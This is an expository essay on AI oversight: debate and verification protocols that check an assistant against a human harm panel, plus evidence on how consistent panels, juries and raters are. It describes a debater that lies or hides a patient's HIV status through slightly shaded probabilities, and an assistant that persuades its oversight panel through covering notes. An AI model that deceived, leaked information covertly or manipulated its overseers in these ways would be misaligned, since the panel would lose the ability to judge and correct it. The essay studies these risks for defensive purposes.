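The theorem assumes that the panel answers randomly. A real panel is more predictable, so if it passes one note about a broken wrist, it will probably pass the next. But a protocol that relies on this pattern treats it as an axiom, and a false axiom can invalidate the proof, as the extract with the false HIV result did.

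### Two debaters and one question

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Their theory assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption in "doubly-efficient" debate, in which an honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself and the verifier needs far less.

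Their simplest protocol, from Theorem 5.3, has three steps. Call the system that supports the claim the defender and its opponent the challenger.

1. The defender writes out the whole computation line by line. For the case notes, this is the panel's verdict on each note, a running record of whether any has been harmful so far, and the conclusion.
2. The challenger names one line that it says is wrong, together with the earlier lines on which it depends.
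3. The verifier reads only those lines. If the disputed line reports a verdict, the verifier puts that one question to the panel. If it is bookkeeping, the verifier redoes the step.

If the conclusion is wrong, at least one line must be wrong given the lines before it, and an honest challenger can find that line by doing the computation itself. If every line is right, a dishonest challenger has no error to point to. The panel spends three minutes instead of 50 hours, and it would still answer only one question even if the university had asked for a million notes.

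The protocol allows cross-examination, so the judge may read selected parts of the transcript and question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The amount of the debate the judge must read is separate from the number of times it consults the panel. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read at most $\log(s)+3$ bits of the debate for a function that a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

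The panel answers fewer questions because the debaters have to work out the other judgments themselves. An honest challenger can find note 613 only if it knows what the panel would say about it. In the theory, both debaters can consult the oracle as often as they need. In practice, they would predict human judgments from their training, and only the verifier would ask real people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the theory may therefore overestimate the debaters' accuracy. They also intend the verifier to consult people only during training. Once the system is in use, the user trusts the defender's output unless the challenger objects.

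Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, proper incentives, and one debater that tells the truth. The last condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold for every subject. Debate can also fail if the hospital uses two copies of the same model, because both may wrongly predict that the panel would pass note 613, and then nobody raises it.

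### When the panel's answers vary

Theorem 5.3 requires a functional oracle, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 6.2 covers panels whose votes vary. It models each verdict as a random draw, so the defender must report probabilities instead of verdicts.

At each line, the defender states the probability that the panel would vote "harmful". The debaters then generate a random number between 0 and 1 that neither can control. Each supplies one number, and the protocol adds the two and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no greater than the stated probability, the protocol records "harmful" for that line. The challenger can stop the debate at any line. The verifier then asks the panel that line's question many times and checks whether the share of "harmful" votes is close enough to the defender's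 figure. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last line stands.

The difficulty is that a defender can shade every probability by an amount too small to detect. Over a thousand lines, these small errors could reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how much they can add up to. Let $M$ be the computation, $O$ the real panel and $O'$ any other panel. $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for every input:

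$$\big|\Pr[M^{O}=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}=1]\big| \ <\ K \times \big(\text{largest gap between } O \text{ and } O' \text{ on any question}\big)$$

Here $M^O=1$ means the computation accepts the claim when it consults $O$. If $K$ is 2, for example, shifting the panel's probabilities by one percentage point changes the final probability by less than two points.

Suppose the computation would accept a true claim at least two thirds of the time and a false one at most a third of the time. Under the theorem, an honest defender of a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest defender of a false claim wins with probability at most 2/5. The verifier asks the panel on the order of $K^2$ questions. For a fixed $K$, this number does not grow with the length of the computation.

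The constants are large, however. The paper sets a precision parameter $d$ to $150K$, rounded up. (This $d$ is unrelated to the earlier limit on flagged disclosures.) To settle a disputed line, the verifier takes $r = 192\,d^2 \ln 100$ votes. With $K=1$, which roughly describes a rule that follows a single verdict:

$$r \ =\ 192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \ \approx\ 19.9 \text{ million}$$

At one minute per vote, that many votes would take about 200 years of full-time work for one line. The votes must also be independent, and repeated votes from the same panel rarely are.

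Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make these constants small. Their proof also works with $d = 12$, which lowers $r$ to about 127,000. An honest defender then still wins at least 56 per cent of the time, and a dishonest one at most 46 per cent. The researchers also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and advise readers to trust that version if in doubt.

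A 3/5 chance of the right result is also far too low for a hospital. The verifier can raise it by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. With the original constants, 691 independent debates are enough to reduce the chance of a wrong result to one in a million. If the challenger stops every debate, the 691 debates would need almost 14 billion votes in total.

The hospital's rule for the case notes is even worse, because $K$ is about 1,000. If each note's chance of a "harmful" vote rises from 0 to 0.01 per cent, the collection's chance of failing rises from 0 to almost 10 per cent. The number of votes grows with $K^2$, so a $K$ of 1,000 multiplies it by a million. Theorem 6.2 saves work only if $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of the computation's length, and a rule that requires every note to pass does not meet that condition. The hospital therefore has a strong reason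 to keep a fixed record of verdicts, so that the one-question protocol applies. The debaters would still have to predict how the panel will vote on notes it has never seen.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even an honest challenger that predicts the panel perfectly can lose if the argument is too large to work through. In debates on hard questions, the debaters break a claim into sub-claims, choose one, and break that down in turn. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest defender can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate.

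For example, suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two different 300-digit primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so the challenger knows the claim is false. The defender divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false, but there is no known fast way to tell which. A challenger that guesses will pick a true sub-claim 999 times in 1,000 and lose.

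*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the challenger's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each sub-claim is true. The defender must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the challenger could give every range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. The defender doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any one of these estimates is wrong.

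This works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The argument from ranges is not stable, because the number is prime if every sub-claim is certain, but probably has a factor if each is only 99.9 per cent likely to be true. The defender therefore has to find an argument that depends less on each sub-claim, and for some true claims there may not be one.

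*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) identifies two further weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. That protocol guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, so the defender may still get away with lying on a few. An honest challenger has a winning strategy against any dishonest defender, but the strategy may depend on how that defender behaves, which makes it hard to learn in training. The paper's own protocol has neither problem. The defender states an answer to each sub-claim. The challenger then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the defender loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round.

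They illustrate this with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose the defender says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the defender is lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. The challenger picks at random from the two thirds and finds a lie with probability at least:

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} \ =\ \frac14$$

If the defender instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single lie could reverse the result, and the challenger would have to check all 50. The measure of sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity and written $\rho$, is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. The protocol sets a limit on $\rho$ in advance, and a defender whose argument exceeds it loses.

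If a debate goes through $h$ rounds before it reaches a question for the panel, one run catches a dishonest defender with probability at least $1/\rho^h$. With five rounds and 99 sub-claims in each, the full argument has $99^5$ questions at the bottom, about 9.5 billion. If $\rho = 4$, each run catches a dishonest defender with probability at least 1 in 1,024. Each run asks the panel one question, so about 3,070 questions are enough to catch a dishonest defender with 95 per cent probability.

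Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such an argument while it treats human judgment as a black box. The number of queries must grow at least in proportion to $\rho^h$, even if an honest challenger helps the judge. This lower bound counts the challenger's queries as well as the judge's, so it sets a minimum on the total work of finding an error. A challenger that could search all 9.5 billion questions would still need to put only one of them to the panel.

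### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues remove the challenger and instead assume that the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. (This $\varepsilon$ is different from the risk in the hospital's guarantee.) To change the output, a prover must then lie about more than that share of the answers, so random checks can find the lie. Against a cheating prover with ordinary computing power, the verifier needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ questions.

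Later questions often depend on earlier answers. For example, the hospital may ask about the distress of a patient's relatives only if the panel has already ruled that the consent form does not cover the family. If the verifier knew in advance which questions the computation would need answered, it could pick some at random and ask the panel those. When it doesn't know, it has to rely on the prover for the list, and the prover may invent an easier one.

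In their solution, the prover commits itself at the start by sending checksums, which are short summaries of all the questions and answers. It later has to prove that the parts it reveals match these checksums. One version of this method keeps the protocol sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the number of questions then also grows with the number of stages at which one question depends on an earlier answer.

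The sensitivity conditions in these three lines of work are closely related. They can be calculated for the hospital's rule and for a more forgiving rule that releases the 1,000 notes if the panel would call most of them harmless:

| Measure of sensitivity | All notes must be harmless, and all are | Most must be harmless, and two thirds are |
|---|---|---|
| $K$, for debate with varying answers | about 1,000 | under 4 |
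| $\rho$, for debate with sub-claims | 1,000 | about 4 |
| $1/\varepsilon$, for a single prover | over 1,000 | about 6 |

The forgiving rule can be verified with few questions, but it would release more than 300 harmful notes. If the hospital instead tolerates harm in up to 5 per cent of the notes, 59 random questions with no "harmful" verdict are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the collection is within that limit, but it may still contain 50 harmful notes. With a single prover, the share of errors the hospital tolerates largely determines how few questions it can ask, and a rule against any harm sets that share at zero.

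Chen and colleagues suggest adding robustness through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority. This helps when a result depends on a few uncertain judgments, but not with the case notes. With one verdict per note, a cheating assistant has to misreport one verdict in 1,000 (0.1 per cent) to hide a harmful note. If five people judge each note, it has to misreport three in 5,000 (0.06 per cent), so random checks are even less likely to find the lie.

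They also show that a single question is enough if the oracle is itself a polynomial of low degree, because the classical methods then work again. A database can be extended into such a polynomial because every entry is already written down. The hospital could do the same with a table of past verdicts, but not with verdicts the panel has yet to give.

Digital signatures offer another way around the impossibility result. In a scheme from Chiesa and colleagues, the oracle signs each answer together with the question. The prover then shows that it holds a complete record of the computation with a valid signature on every answer, so the verifier does not need to consult the oracle. At the hospital, an outside auditor could confirm the result without asking the panel anything. But the panel must first give and sign all 1,000 verdicts, which takes the full 50 hours, so signatures save work only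 from the second check onward.

Signed answers also protect patients' privacy. Without signatures, the auditor can check a verdict on a note only by showing the note to the panel, and therefore has to see it. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable in general. For some computations, no protocol can keep the confidential data from the verifier, even if the verifier does more work than the computation itself, and adding a second debater does not change this. With signed answers, the prover can convince the auditor that a valid record exists without revealing anything else about it.

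An honest-looking debate can also leak information. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a defender that reaches the right verdict but shifts each reported probability slightly to signal a hidden fact. It might shift them up if the patient has HIV and down if he does not. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol with $K=1$, shifts below 1/2,400 hardly affect the defender's chance of winning, but they leak a substantial amount only over millions of lines. Holland and colleagues' partial remedy lets the challenger object to a consistent slant over many lines, even if no single line is far enough off to challenge.

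### Checkers who make mistakes

All of these protocols assume that when the verifier consults a person, the person's answer is correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a claim is true or false regardless of what the person checking it decides, and that person sometimes makes mistakes.

Suppose the assistant claims that most of the 1,000 case notes come with a signed consent form, and lists 667 that supposedly do. A clerk picks notes from the list at random and looks for the form. If the claim is false, each pick exposes it with probability at least 1/4, as with the published papers, so a false claim passes a perfect check with probability at most $q = 0.75$. If the clerk carries out each check correctly with probability at least $c$, a false claim passes with probability at most:

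$$\bar q \ =\ 1 - c\,(1-q)$$

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by $1/\bar q$. The clerk accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$ and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clerk then accepts a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, however the assistant adapts its answers.

With $\delta = 0.05$, a perfect clerk needs 11 passed checks. A clerk with $c = 0.9$ has $\bar q = 0.775$ and needs 12, so its mistakes add only one check to the number needed to guard against false claims. They have a much larger effect on true claims. A true claim must pass every check, and the theorem guarantees this only with probability $0.9^{12}$, or 28 per cent, even if the assistant always answers properly. With $c = 0.99$, the guaranteed probability is about 90 per cent. Adding more checks makes the clerk less likely to accept a false claim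 but more likely to reject a true one from an honest assistant.

The guarantee requires somebody to know $c$. For consent forms, the hospital can measure it by giving the clerk files whose contents it already knows. For harm, the hospital would need a set of disclosures whose harmfulness it had established without relying on the panel. Like the miss rate $m$, $c$ must hold for whatever answer the assistant gives. For the message that names a village and a rare diagnosis, $c$ could be close to zero.

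Robustness partly protects against mistakes by the panel as well as lies by the prover. If a computation can tolerate changes to 5 per cent of the answers, and the panel would be wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of its questions, the panel's mistakes don't change the output. The rule for the case notes has no such tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) leave open whether debate can be made to work when the oracle gets some questions wrong.

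The theorems about debate and single provers therefore establish that a result agrees with the panel's answers, not that those answers are true. If the panel only reports harm, its miss rate $m$ still applies in full, and debate may discourage challengers from pointing out harms the panel misses. Suppose note 613 is the one with the village and the rare diagnosis. If an honest challenger names it and the panel sees nothing wrong, the defender wins. A challenger trained on such results will learn not to name notes like this one.

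## How consistent and accurate are real panels?

The theorems about debate assume the panel's answers are correct, so the protection they offer depends on how consistent and accurate real panels are. The closest evidence comes from research ethics committees, mock juries and people paid to rate users' requests to AI systems or the systems' outputs. None of them did exactly the same job as the hospital's panel, but they all judged harm or wrongdoing, and researchers could give the same case to many of them.

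### One protocol, twelve committees

A medical study in Britain's National Health Service needs approval from a research ethics committee, but only from one, even if the study runs at many hospitals. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, tested whether the choice of committee matters. They designed a real trial in premature babies to compare two common practices, stopping or continuing milk feeds during a blood transfusion. With help from the authority that oversees the committees, they sent the same application to twelve of them, whose members did not know that other committees were reviewing it. The most contentious feature was opt-out consent, which meant that the trial would enrol every eligible baby unless the parents objected.

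Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Two of the twelve chosen at random would reach opposite decisions 41 per cent of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs). The twelve may not be typical, since only 27 of the 88 committees invited had agreed to take part.

The committees disagreed mainly about opt-out consent. Nine raised concerns about it, and six of those still approved the trial after the researchers replied. Only one committee questioned the short information sheet, and none objected to collecting the data from electronic patient records.

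Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two similar exercises. In one, fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion, which asks for changes or answers before a final decision, and six gave an unfavourable one. In the other, twenty committees reviewed a study of boxes in which newborn babies sleep beside their parents. Fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. These committees knew they were taking part in an exercise. They could not question the researchers, and some of the unfavourable opinions might have changed if they had been able to.

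The committees' reasons varied even more than their decisions. The fifteen committees that reviewed the herbal trial raised 130 different themes, and only eight of those came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each committee's themes that most committees had raised. This share averaged 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the neonatal trial. They found nothing in the minutes that clearly explained why similar discussions ended in different decisions.

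This counts somewhat against premise voting, which builds the panel's verdict from its views on consent and on the patient's interests. If panels differ more in their reasons than in their verdicts, a proof that reuses the reasons depends on the less consistent of the two. However, the scores measure which issues a committee chose to raise, not how it would have answered a specific question if asked. The hospital can ask its panel the same two questions every time.

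Other committees have agreed completely. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed one protocol at fourteen American hospitals. All fourteen approved it without revisions, and all but one reviewed it independently. *Ethical and coordinative challenges in setting up a national cohort study* reports that German ethics committees directly approved 26 of 35 initial submissions for one study during the COVID-19 pandemic and approved the rest after major revisions. Some of these committees adopted an earlier committee's decision, though, which makes their agreement less informative.

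Part of the difference probably lies in how contested each study was. Suppose the hospital draws two panels of twelve at random from a large population, and each panel calls a disclosure harmful if at least seven members do. The chance that the panels disagree depends heavily on how divided the population is:

| Share of the population that would vote "harmful" | Chance that the two panels disagree |
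|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 50% | 47% |

A hospital that tests its panel only on routine requests will therefore find it very consistent, and learn almost nothing about the contested ones.

### Juries agree about blame but not about money

*Punitive Damages*, a book on how juries decide, describes two Alabama juries that heard identical cases against the car maker BMW in the same court, before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and the other awarded none. The book also reports experiments with more than 600 mock juries and more than 8,000 citizens eligible for jury service. The juries tended to agree in their moral judgments of the defendant's conduct, but their awards were erratic.

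*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) had found the same pattern in personal injury cases. People largely agreed on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how severe the punishment should be. Their dollar awards varied far more, as did those of "synthetic juries" assembled from individual answers. *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade) reports that ratings on a 0 to 6 scale were uniform across race, age, education, wealth and gender.

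The researchers attribute the erratic awards to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit. Two jurors who are equally outraged may write down $1 million and $50 million. Most people use a rating scale with a fixed top and bottom in roughly similar ways, so if the hospital ever wants its panel to judge how bad a disclosure is, it should ask for a rating on such a scale rather than an amount of compensation.

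### What happens when the members change

Before today's chatbots, researchers studied disagreement among raters mainly through toxic online comments. *Jury Learning* (2022) describes software that predicts how individual raters would judge a comment and lets an operator choose the mix of people whose predicted votes count. When 18 moderators of online communities each composed a jury, their choices changed the software's classification of 14 per cent of the comments. The software predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

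For any verdict, the software can find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse it. A hospital could use this to find fragile verdicts. If replacing one member would reverse the decision on a discharge summary, the verifier probably shouldn't use that decision to settle a million extracts.

DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, moved the question from online comments to the safety of conversations with AI. About 123 people rated each item. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives its agreement score as 0.24, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That looks hopeless for a proof, but it describes single raters, and a panel averages over several. If 0.24 is roughly the correlation between two randomly chosen raters, a standard formula gives the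 correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of twelve:

$$\frac{12 \times 0.24}{1 + 11 \times 0.24} \ \approx\ 0.79$$

So two panels can agree fairly well on which conversations are worse even when any two of their members hardly agree. They will still differ on many cases near the line between harmful and harmless.

The newest evidence covers borderline cases, which earlier datasets did not systematically seek out. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100. They used a language model to write versions of each request at eleven levels of harm and picked mostly from the middle levels. Average ratings rose with the intended level (rank correlation 0.59). Raters disagreed most from the middle of the scale to fairly near the top. One request that divided them asked which objects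 the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

There is only weak evidence that such disagreements follow age, sex or politics, or that a panel balanced on these would give a stable verdict. In *PluriHarms*, the raters' measured traits, including values, empathy and background, explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in ratings, or 6.9 per cent once the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27 per cent. The study's design partly accounts for this gap, because most of the variation was between requests. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give slightly higher ratings, while men, liberals and the more educated tended to give slightly lower ones. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* also finds only a weak demographic signal in DICES, but a strong one,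 especially for age, in a dataset on toxic comments.

Studies of AI-generated images find somewhat clearer gaps between groups. *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women gave higher harm ratings than men. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored how harmful or offensive they personally found the images on a scale from 0 to 4, and group averages ranged from 0.77 to 1.2. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the same images, every group's average rose, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from 0.43 to 0.21.

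The hospital's question is closer to the second of these, since its panelists judge harm to a patient rather than to themselves. Asking about other people may therefore make the verdict depend less on who sits on the panel, but it won't necessarily make the verdict more accurate. People who guess at others' reactions may all give the same conventional answer, which could miss the unusual reasons a patient in hiding has to worry.

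The *PluriHarms* data also suggest how to train a surrogate. Given 100 of one person's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 predicted that person's other ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100. With the group's average ratings instead, its error was about 26 points, compared with 39 for random guessing. A surrogate that predicts each member's rating separately and then counts the predicted votes should therefore do better than one trained on pooled verdicts, but an error of 20 points is large for any case near the threshold. Newer models may reduce this error, but they cannot remove any part that comes from people rating the same thing differently on different days.

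### What discussion does to a verdict

The hospital's panel could vote by post or meet and talk. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, compared mock jurors' judgments before and after they deliberated. Deliberation raised dollar awards, which the researchers call a severity shift. They attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards even less predictable.

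Discussion had a different effect on ratings of punishment severity, raising the high ones and lowering the low ones. If the hospital's panel behaved like this, a disclosure that its members first rated at 4.5 out of 6 might end at 5, and one first rated at 1.5 might end at 1. With the line between harmful and harmless at 3, neither verdict would change, although both would look more decisive. An auditor would be wrong to take the larger majorities as a sign of greater accuracy.

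Discussion sometimes barely changes how much a panel agrees. In a Delphi study, experts score items in rounds and see one another's answers in between. *Identifying Differences in Frames of Reference That Are Hard to Reconcile* describes one in the Netherlands, about care for people with several problems at once. After the panellists saw one another's scores and reasons, overall consensus went from 55 to 56 per cent in the first wave and stayed at 60 and 61 per cent in the other two.

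Neither study measured accuracy or tested a good reason for discussion, which is that one member may know something the others don't. If one of the twelve has heard about the court order, a meeting can correct eleven mistaken votes on the night call. The hospital could get much of this benefit by having members exchange facts first, vote in writing, and argue only afterwards.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

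In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than the people who make it up. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and eleven people vote on it independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{\,11-k} \ \approx\ 0.92$$

As the number of members grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. But if members are more often wrong than right, adding more makes the majority less likely to be right. When each member is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right only 25 per cent of the time. Members might be wrong more often than right about the message that gives a village and a rare diagnosis, because most people look for a name.

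If each of the hospital's twelve members is right 70 per cent of the time about harmful and harmless disclosures alike, the panel, with its threshold of seven, misses 11.8 per cent of harms and wrongly judges 3.9 per cent of harmless disclosures to be harmful. Lowering the threshold to six swaps the two figures. The guarantee limits harm but not false alarms, so on these assumptions the hospital should choose six, which cuts the miss rate $m$ to a third.

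All this depends on independence. Suppose each of the eleven voters is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but on one request in five the form leaves out a crucial fact and misleads everyone. On the other four in five, each voter must then be right 87.5 per cent of the time, since $0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.7$. A majority of eleven such voters is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Over all requests, the majority is right with probability:

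$$0.2 \times 0 \ +\ 0.8 \times 0.999 \ \approx\ 0.80$$

The shared error reduces the panel's accuracy from 92 to 80 per cent, and adding members cannot raise it above 80. The same problem arises in the night call, where a hundred more members would also believe the caller, but a clerk who checked for court orders could prevent the mistake.

Discussion can also create shared errors. If ten members of a panel of eleven follow whoever speaks first, the panel is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one person alone.

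Shared errors are also hard to see in the voting record. When every panel member makes the same mistake, the unanimous vote looks the same as one in an easy case. The hospital therefore cannot estimate how common shared errors are by measuring how often panel members agree.

### What could accuracy be measured against?

Disagreement between panels limits how accurate they can be. The twelve committees split nine to three on whether opt-out consent was valid for the neonatal trial, so if the question had a correct answer, at most 75 per cent of them were right. It may have had no correct answer until the committees decided, in which case none of them was wrong. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because the fourteen American hospitals could all have been wrong.

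To get a floor, the hospital needs to know which disclosures were harmful without relying on the panel. One source is old disclosures that had plain consequences, such as a patient losing his job after his employer read his file. The hospital can mix these cases with ordinary ones and show the panel only what was known before the outcome. If the panel judges every disclosure in a random sample of 300 such cases harmful, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the panel misses fewer than 1 per cent of disclosures of this kind.

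That figure would cover only clear harms that were discovered. For example, a patient whose insurer raised his premium may never have learned why. It also would not limit $m$ for an assistant that searches for replies the panel will pass. The reverse test is even weaker, because a disclosure that happened to cause no damage may still have been reckless.

The hospital can also test the facts on which a judgment of harm depends. The panel can predict whether a neighbour could identify the patient from a message, and the hospital can then ask volunteers to try this with messages about invented patients. This would expose the mistake about the village and the rare diagnosis. It would not settle whether being identified harmed the patient, but many of the panel's worst errors are likely to be factual.

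The hospital could also compare its twelve members with a much larger group, such as the 123 raters for each item in DICES. This measures how far a small panel departs from the population it came from, but it does not detect anything the whole population overlooks.

If the panel decides what harm is, its verdicts cannot be measured for accuracy in this sense. The tests on facts are still useful, because a definition that counts only informed members' votes requires someone to check who was informed.

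### Ranking harms without agreeing on a threshold

Much of the disagreement may be about where to draw the line for "harmful" rather than how serious each case is, which would be the best reason for optimism about panels. Suppose all twelve members rate the seriousness of a disclosure at 3 out of 6. Seven of them call anything rated 3 or above "harmful", and five start at 4. The vote is seven to five for "harmful", although the members agree on how serious the disclosure is. If one of the seven is replaced by someone who starts at 4, the vote is tied.

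The jury experiments support this reply. Kahneman and colleagues found that people agreed on severity but made erratic awards, and in *Deliberating about Dollars* the awards were again the unpredictable part. The ratings of AI output are harder to interpret, because an agreement score like the one for DICES falls both when people rank cases differently and when they rank them alike but use the scale differently. The reply fits the ethics committees worst. According to Trace and Kolstoe, two of the three committees that rejected the neonatal trial considered opt-out consent inappropriate for any randomised trial. The other committees did not accept that principle, so adjusting a threshold would not reconcile them.

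Where people do rank harms alike, the hospital can write a specification that uses only the ranking. It picks a reference disclosure $r$ that it is willing to defend in public, such as confirming the time of an appointment to the relative who drives the patient there. The rule becomes:

$$\text{disclose } x \text{ only if the panel ranks } x \text{ as no more harmful than } r$$

The guarantee then limits the chance that the assistant ever discloses anything worse than $r$. Patients can read $r$ and decide whether they accept it, which they can't do with a threshold inside each panel member's head. Whoever picks $r$ still chooses the threshold, but does so once and openly. Li, Mire and colleagues similarly used reference cases to fix the ends of their scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about child trafficking at 100.

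A ranking is also enough for a rule that the assistant must send the least harmful available reply. If the panel ranks refusal along with the other replies, the rule can account for harm from refusing, which the original guarantee ignores. For example, an emergency doctor who asks about allergies would get an answer, because the panel would rank withholding it as more harmful. However, the rule does not ensure that the least harmful reply is acceptable.

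The hospital cannot use a ranking alone to limit the total harm over a year. From a ranking, it could know that a leaked psychiatric file is worse than a leaked appointment time, but not whether it is worse than fifty of them. For that it would need magnitudes, on which the mock jurors did worst.

Majority rankings can also be circular, as Condorcet discovered. Suppose three members rank two disclosures, $x$ and $y$, and the reference $r$ from most to least harmful as $x, y, r$; $y, r, x$; and $r, x, y$. By two votes to one each time, $x$ is worse than $y$, $y$ is worse than $r$, and $r$ is worse than $x$. Under the rule, the assistant may disclose $x$ but not $y$, although most of the panel thinks $x$ is more harmful. The hospital can avoid this by having each member rate every disclosure from 0 to 6 and ranking the disclosures by their average ratings, since averages cannot be circular.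 The ranking then depends on members using the scale in similar ways, as Sunstein and colleagues found people did when rating outrage and punishment in personal injury cases.

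## What if the system can influence the panel?

The assistant could change how panel members judge its drafts. Suppose the hospital lets it attach a covering note to each draft it sends the panel, explaining why the requester needs the information. The assistant keeps adjusting its notes to whatever gets drafts approved. After some months the notes are long, confident and full of facts, and the members approve far more drafts than before. If harm is defined as whatever the panel will call harmful, the assistant has reduced harm by persuading the panel, without withholding any information.

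### A verdict that depends on the policy

Until now, the panel's verdict $H_P(s,a)$ has depended only on the situation and the response. Let $z_t$ be the panel's state of mind when request $t$ arrives, meaning everything about the members that affects their votes. Let $\pi$ be the assistant's policy, the rule by which it chooses its responses and notes. Earlier notes affect later states of mind, so $z_t$ depends on $\pi$, and the hospital's guarantee becomes:

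$$\Pr_{M,\pi}\big[\,\text{for some } t \le T:\ a_t \in D \ \text{and}\ H_P(s_t,a_t,z_t)=1\,\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

The assistant can lower this probability by changing $a_t$, which means disclosing less, or by changing $z_t$, which means persuading the panel. Both count equally toward the guarantee.

A proof that leaves out $z_t$ fails at any step that assumes a verdict given at one time still holds at another, because the assistant can now make that assumption false by influencing the panel. The same problem affects surrogates trained on old votes and error rates measured before the assistant started work.

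Even if the assistant persuades the panel to pass a draft, the gate between the assistant and the outgoing mail still works as proved. That is all the hospital could ask for on the deciding reading, but on the reporting reading, persuasion raises the panel's miss rate $m$.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how easily a system can acquire a reason to persuade people. The system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him believe the theories, and he rates each later exposure at +100. His ratings add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises their sum will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

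They also prove a more general result for simple settings where the person has two possible states of mind. If the person's average rating after the change would exceed the best average without it by some margin, influencing the person is the best policy over a long enough period. Making the system plan only one step ahead does not reliably help. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later, so a short-sighted system uses more of it.

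### How persuasive are current systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people to persuade and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

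Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved people 13 to 14 points toward the position. Random members of the public moved them 4.7 points, and professional canvassers 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, or 9.7 after practising against the AI that beat them. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

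The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

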